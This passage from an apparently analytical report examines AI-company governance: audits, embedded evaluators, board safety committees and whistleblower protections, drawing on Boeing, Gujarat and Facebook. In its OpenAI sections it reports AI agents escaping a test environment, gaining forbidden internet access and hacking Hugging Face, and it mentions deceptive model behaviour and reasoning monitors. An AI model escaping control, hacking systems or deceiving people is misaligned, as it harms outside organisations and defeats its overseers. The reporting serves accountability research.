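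Both arguments are right about how founder control works, but the record at Meta supports the critics. The company has spent heavily for years against investors' wishes, yet it accepted strict time limits for teenagers only in order to end a trial. Voting control gives a founder who cares about safety more freedom to pay for it, but leaves everyone else with very little protection if the founder does not care, loses interest or hands the shares to someone with other plans.

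### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing has no controlling founder, and its directors had strong reasons to improve their oversight. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee under Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral. The company also created a product safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the businesses whose aircraft they designed. Boeing therefore made many of the changes that people now recommend to AI companies.

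Shareholders sued Boeing's directors under the Caremark rule, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim to go ahead. The complaint alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and that the board had no regular time to discuss safety and no way to hear staff's safety concerns directly. It also alleged that the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

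The two sides settled for $237.5 million without the directors admitting wrongdoing. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson for certain staff to take concerns to. By early 2022 the board therefore had better information, more expertise and a committee with time to use them.

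On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could find no record of the removal, so no inspector had checked the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

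An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes began studying Boeing's safety culture in 2023, before the accident. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff. Boeing had written procedures for managing safety, but many employees did not understand them or know how to report a concern. Some doubted that reports would stay confidential.

The panel did find that a new reporting line had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with the Boeing employees who approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But managers could still punish them through salary decisions and the rankings that determined who lost work in a downturn.

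Boeing's board committee may have prevented other failures. The company also lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic, which no board committee could have avoided. But after five years of closer attention from the board, workers still failed to record the removal of a safety-critical part. OpenAI's committee has a similar problem, because directors who review finished models may hear nothing about what AI agents are doing in a test environment.

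Boeing changed its bonuses two months after the accident. Before the change, financial results determined 75 per cent of the annual award. Afterwards, safety and quality measures determined 60 per cent of it in the division that builds airliners, six times the weight of security in Nadella's bonus. The change applied to ordinary staff as well as executives, so it covered people who were much closer to the work of building aircraft than the directors were.

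The results since then are encouraging but hard to attribute to the bonuses. After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines. By then Boeing also had a new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, and had slowed production to fix recurring defects. Whatever the bonus plan rewarded, managers needed the FAA's approval to exceed the limit.

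## Internal audit and outside auditors

Boeing's directors were getting regular safety reports before the panel blew out over Portland, but nobody could report the missing inspection because the factory had never recorded the work. An auditor could have looked for that kind of gap by picking a few aircraft and comparing the records with the work done on them. Audits help a board by giving it information that managers have not filtered. If the auditor also publishes its findings, outsiders can check what the company claims about itself.

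### Four kinds of check

An internal audit unit works for the company but reports to the board. It can look into any part of the business at any time, and the company has little reason to hide trade secrets from it. But its staff depend on the company for their careers, and their reports rarely become public.

Wells Fargo had internal auditors throughout the years when its branch staff were opening accounts without customers' permission. An investigation published by the bank's independent directors in 2017 found that the auditors had generally judged the controls against sales misconduct to be effective. The auditors had not tried to find out why staff were misbehaving, so they never questioned the sales targets. An AI company's internal auditors could make the same mistake if they confirmed that staff had run every required test but didn't ask whether the launch date left time to act on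 the results.

An outside auditor works for a separate organisation and checks a company's practices against a stated standard, as an accounting firm does with a company's accounts. At an AI company, the auditor might check whether managers follow the safety framework and whether the people who officially have the power to stop a launch can do so in practice.

Model testing covers much less. Outside specialists measure what a model can do or try to make it misbehave, usually shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. The results show little about how the company makes decisions.

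An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's. The assessor can watch a model being developed, read internal records and ask staff what worries them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued for embedded assessors in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work, but an evaluator who arrives just before a release will miss whatever went wrong in the months before.

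### How a company can weaken an audit

Suppose an AI company has promised not to release any model that greatly helps hackers until its safeguards pass a test. It hires an outside auditor to check whether it keeps the promise.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit. The company can restrict it to released models, which leaves out the ones only its staff use, or to a product whose records it knows are in order. They then need a standard to audit against. A company that writes its own can choose a vague one, such as "adequate safeguards", which almost any company could claim to meet. It is much easier to judge whether a company meets a standard that requires its safeguards to block at least 990 of 1,000 hacking requests chosen by the auditor.

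The auditor next asks for access to test results, launch records and staff. A reluctant company can provide summaries instead of originals, send documents just before the deadline, or have a manager sit in on interviews.

What an audit finds depends heavily on who picks the sample. Suppose the company made 40 launch decisions in a year and broke its own rule in four of them. An auditor who picks ten decisions at random has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. With 20 decisions, the chance is about 95 per cent. If the company picks the sample, it can leave out all four.

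The auditor then sends the company a draft to check for factual errors, and the company may use the opportunity to bargain over the wording. An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to give way. In early 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected some of its judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

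In its formal response, the company says which findings it accepts, who will deal with them and by when. It can accept every finding but assign the work to someone without a budget. It can also delay publication until after the launch, remove evidence from the report or keep the report private. METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. That option may have helped persuade four rivals to take part, but it means readers cannot tell whether a fifth company dropped out.

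The auditor should return some months later to check whether the company has fixed the problems. The company can avoid an awkward second visit by hiring a different auditor.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a plant that broke pollution limits.

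However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the readings properly. Some auditors had probably taken no readings at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to test a different system. It included all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. In each region, half the plants, chosen at random, switched to the new system while the others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

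1. Each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate these re-checks showed them to be.

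Each plant had a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, so if an auditor had falsified readings at ten plants, the agency would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of re-checking at least one of them.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below the limit, presumably because a plant that passes by a wide margin attracts more suspicion. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

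Auditors under the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The new system raised the reported figures by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which removed at least half of the error. The plants then cut their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

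Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They found some separate, weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The other parts probably depended on each other. Because auditors were randomly assigned, a plant could not replace one who gave it a bad report, but without re-checks an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still made up the numbers.

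Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Experts may disagree more about whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough than about how polluted a plant's wastewater is. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. More honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the reports had gone only to the plants' managers.

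### Facebook's clean reports

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The resulting order required an outside assessor to report on its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Privacy only partly overlaps with safety, but the case shows that a company can pass its assessments while something is going badly wrong.

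Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to assess its privacy controls, and the firm's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that they were working effectively. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed data from a quiz app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The app had collected information about quiz-takers and their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it might have affected 87 million people. The public learned the size of the leak from the press in 2018, not from an assessment.

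In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue the year before, and imposed a much stricter order. The assessor now had to do its own sampling and testing and could not rely mainly on what managers said. Facebook still paid the assessor, but the FTC could approve or remove it. Facebook's board had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, and the assessor had to report to it every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face criminal penalties for a false statement.

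Staff and regulators later doubted that Facebook had changed its practices enough. In 2021 privacy engineers in its advertising business wrote in an internal document that the company lacked an "adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. The news site Motherboard published the document in 2022. Meta replied that it did not describe all of the company's controls.

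In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order, partly by misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids. It also said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that put the public at substantial risk. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt. Two years later Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, alleged in a lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. Meta rejected the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

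Baig's allegations are unproven, and Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. The stricter order seems to have produced better audits, since the new assessor reported serious weaknesses where the old one had given its approval. It is less clear that Meta fixed them, even though the order was legally binding and carried heavy penalties. A company that hires an assessor voluntarily can ignore the findings at much less risk.

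### What assessors can see inside AI companies

AI developers have only recently begun to let outsiders examine more than their models. METR, the best-known evaluator, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it. At level 1, which matches the best practice of early 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level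 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse once the facts behind them change, because a company can alter a model within days. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work and influence if companies followed its advice.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank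 examiners, who also work inside the companies they oversee. But bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

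| Assessor | Access | What the company can remove | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, without a veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and employees | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two reports and an account of how restrictions affected them |
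| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and selected tests and records | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results for released models, and which requests OpenAI refused |

The other two agreements are quite different from each other. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a possible takeover target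 is poorly placed to audit OpenAI independently.

OpenAI's terms are most restrictive on contact with staff. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager has hidden a test result is therefore unlikely to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to talk to more employees, that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to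 deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results, so it can't warn the public about a dangerous model before release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives Zico Kolter and the rest of the committee a source of information that does not depend on OpenAI's managers.

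### What the findings have changed

Companies act quickly on findings that are easy to address. In 2025 a US government testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent, which can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

A better test came the same year, when Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely solved the problem. Apollo may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour and might have fixed it anyway.

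METR has also prompted changes to what Anthropic tells the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that the company's models might automate AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the updated review described. This is useful, but correcting a report costs a company much less than delaying a model.

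A later case shows why access to private documents matters. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report was less certain, with a central estimate of slightly less than twice as fast and a statement that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would probably have passed it.

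METR published its own assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in November. It says that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team. The company said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. METR could still tell readers that it had lost important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field, and some have called for new regulation. There is no sign yet that it has led Anthropic to slow its research.

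So far, outside assessors have got companies to fix flaws and improve reports. No publicly documented case shows an assessor stopping a release that the company's leaders wanted. But embedded assessment is only a few weeks old, and the four OpenAI projects have had little time to produce results.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that the companies choose their assessors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

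Some outside evaluators have more obvious financial conflicts of interest than others. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR relies mostly on donations. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. A harsh report on Anthropic could therefore harm Accenture's business.

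Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). But even an unpaid assessor needs the company's permission to come back, so refusing fees removes only part of the pressure to be lenient.

The companies' case for confidentiality is partly right. An account of how a safeguard works may help someone get around it, and details of a training method could save a rival months of work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with what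 an evaluator needs to judge risk.

Confidentiality can justify withholding evidence from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from the board. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving directors the full report and publishing a summary or redacted version, which is roughly what Transluce has agreed with OpenAI. Requiring a director who has read the full report to approve any redactions would make it harder for the company to remove something merely because it was embarrassing.

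Few people have the expertise to tell whether a training run has taught a model to deceive, and many of them have worked at an AI company or know people who do. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. A rule that excluded everyone with social ties to the industry might leave mostly people who don't know what to look for. It is more realistic to ban financial interests, require evaluators to disclose their other ties and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

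The White House accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complained that the accord does not say who qualifies or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from them. But she is right that without such rules, one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could say they had kept the same promise.

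The AI agreements announced so far lack most of what made the Gujarat system different. The companies choose the assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work there. No common pool pays for the work, no second organisation makes surprise re-checks and nobody earns more for being accurate. The assessors have the right to tell the public about the restrictions they worked under, which is useful, but readers learn from this only that evidence is missing.

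AI companies could copy much of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a shared fund, whose administrator would choose each company's assessor at random from a list of qualified groups. Even with only four or five groups on the list, no company could pick the friendliest or drop one that had criticised it. A second group could repeat a random fifth of the checks under the same confidentiality rules. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

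## Staff who raise concerns

A company's staff are there every day and often notice a danger long before anyone else, including outside assessors, who see the company for only weeks or months at a time. For a warning to change a decision, someone has to notice the problem, speak up and reach a person with the power to act. That person has to give a real answer, even if it is a reasoned no. The employee must also not suffer for speaking up, or colleagues will keep the next warning to themselves.

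A warning can fail at any of these five steps. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about a third of warnings get through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making one step perfect raises the share to only 41 per cent, so a new hotline does little good at a company where executives ignore warnings.

### What makes people report

Amy Edmondson uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed errors more often, and tended to perform better. The study can't rule out that success made people feel safe. Psychological safety also mainly helps people speak, and doesn't oblige managers to act on what they hear.

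Aviation has gone further by changing how reports are handled. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

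The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. It removes identifying details and circulates the lessons across the industry. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and roughly 8,000 a month by the late 2010s, a much larger increase than the growth in air traffic explains.

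Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment for most of what they reported, and made it an offence to reveal who they were. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. At least some of the increase was probably due to more reporting rather than more incidents. Because the changes came together, the figures cannot separate the effects of immunity, confidentiality and compulsory reporting.

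More reports can also be a good sign in ordinary companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal hotlines of roughly a thousand listed American companies. Companies with more reports (by one standard deviation) had about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less to settle them. This may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, but the result still gives directors a reason to worry about a hotline that receives no reports.

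Aviation's methods would not fully transfer to an AI company. A pilot usually reports her own mistake, whereas a safety researcher often criticises her boss's decision. Removing the researcher's name doesn't hide her identity if only three people knew about the test she describes. The case for sharing lessons between companies is stronger. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. A shared, confidential reporting system might have let one company learn from another's near miss.

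### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI introduced no new security measures in response, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story whose reporters had seen the messages. Months after the emails, in July 2026, models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and at least one other organisation.

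The two employees had noticed a problem and reported it to people who could act. Their warning failed because those people addressed the schedule in their reply and not the risk.

OpenAI's own findings suggest the employees had identified a real weakness. The company already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, with the benefit of hindsight. The full emails are not public, so it is unclear whether the employees had asked for this kind of monitoring.

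Other warnings failed at different steps. In late May an internal team saw an AI agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the server crash in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and OpenAI has not said publicly why the team's observation did not reach them. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June knew about the message board but misjudged the danger and let the test continue.

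OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings had contributed to the attack. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI says in its full technical report that responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This would make pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. That is a real improvement for someone deciding under pressure in the middle of the night.

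The rule suits alerts about something a model has just done. It is harder to apply to an email warning that nobody is monitoring a test, because there may be no misbehaviour to report yet. OpenAI could handle such warnings similarly by requiring the executive who rejects one to explain in writing why the risk is acceptable, and by sending the exchange to the board's safety committee.

OpenAI disputes that it neglects warnings. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times story, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for them and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers find, though he accepted that it needed to improve faster. Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its security chief, made many of the daily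 security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If so, employees who disagreed with Brockman would have had few people above him to turn to.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board, starting before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, reprinted by AsiaOne, 2026). Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls and invested heavily in security. The story also reports that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production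 engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure.

Moving that many engineers is expensive, as were OpenAI's later pauses in training. But the company acted after a public disaster, so this is poor evidence that staff warnings alone would have been enough. Accounts of the warnings are also biased, because journalists look for the ones that came true. Executives also receive many that come to nothing, and a company that delayed a launch for every warning might never release anything. A log of every concern, the response and what happened afterwards would let a board see whether executives were dismissing concerns that turned out to be justified.

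### Three dismissals

About two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, it fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports incompatible accounts from OpenAI and three employees it fired. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups, but he denies giving them any company secrets. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI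 fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

The public evidence is too limited to decide who is right. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, including those who work on safety. An internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR said that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and that it strongly agrees with the three employees' recommendations on outside research and monitoring.

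The dismissals can still frighten colleagues, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Staff need to trust that punishment is fair, as Reason argued. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak said to METR can't tell how to avoid being dismissed too, so the safest course is to say nothing to METR. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing secrets by giving each dismissed employee written reasons and letting the board's safety committee review the case.

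In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for alleged leaking, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said that a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied this, and there was no independent finding to settle the matter for the staff who remained.

### Leaving, and what the law protects

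Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released former staff from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. Altman said he had not known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers.

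A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. It also affects staff who are not planning to go, because they know what they will have to sign when they eventually leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI trying to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was suitable to publish.

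In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI and the rest from Google DeepMind, published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their allegation that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke about safety. The employees asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and promise not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They mainly argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law.

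OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. The policy includes an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full policy. Publishing a policy lets applicants and outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but the company usually investigates alleged breaches itself.

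California has since filled part of the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier AI to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who reported every month and share reports with their directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

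These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors who label data and product engineers who happen to see something alarming. They cover reports to managers and authorities but not to journalists. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring might have qualified if their jobs fitted the definition and they had reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe or a breach of the law. Because the law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, an employee who can point to a broken promise in the framework has a much easier case than one with a general worry.

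In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go public. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive helps most with how companies respond to warnings, which is what failed at OpenAI, where executives answered a warning about risk with a deadline. It does little for staff in San Francisco. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even if no law has been broken. American staff already have some protection if they report securities fraud, which would include lying to investors about safety.

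A company could voluntarily close most of these gaps by using its employment contracts to extend the Californian protections to everyone who works for it, including contractors. Staff could then enforce the promise in court, so it would protect them better than a policy that managers can rewrite.

### What happens to people who speak out

The best-known disclosure at a technology company came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who gave US authorities and The Wall Street Journal the internal documents behind the 2021 reports on Instagram. Less than two weeks after the first articles, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Arturo Béjar raised his concerns internally that autumn, emailing Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about harm to teenagers on Instagram. He told the US Senate in 2023 that Zuckerberg had never replied.

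Going public also got attention in 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR reports that lawmakers took notice and that many people, including some AI executives, called for ways to avert a disaster. Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access the same month, though he was responding to much more than one resignation.

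Outsiders rarely hear about private warnings that worked, because an engineer who persuades her manager to fix a flaw has no need to testify to Congress about it. These cases therefore make public warnings look more effective than private ones.

Employees who go public can damage their careers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases in which a named employee revealed the fraud, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where the law often lets whistleblowers share what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Employees who raise safety concerns can rarely earn such a reward, because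 their warnings seldom lead to any money being recovered.

### When staff act together

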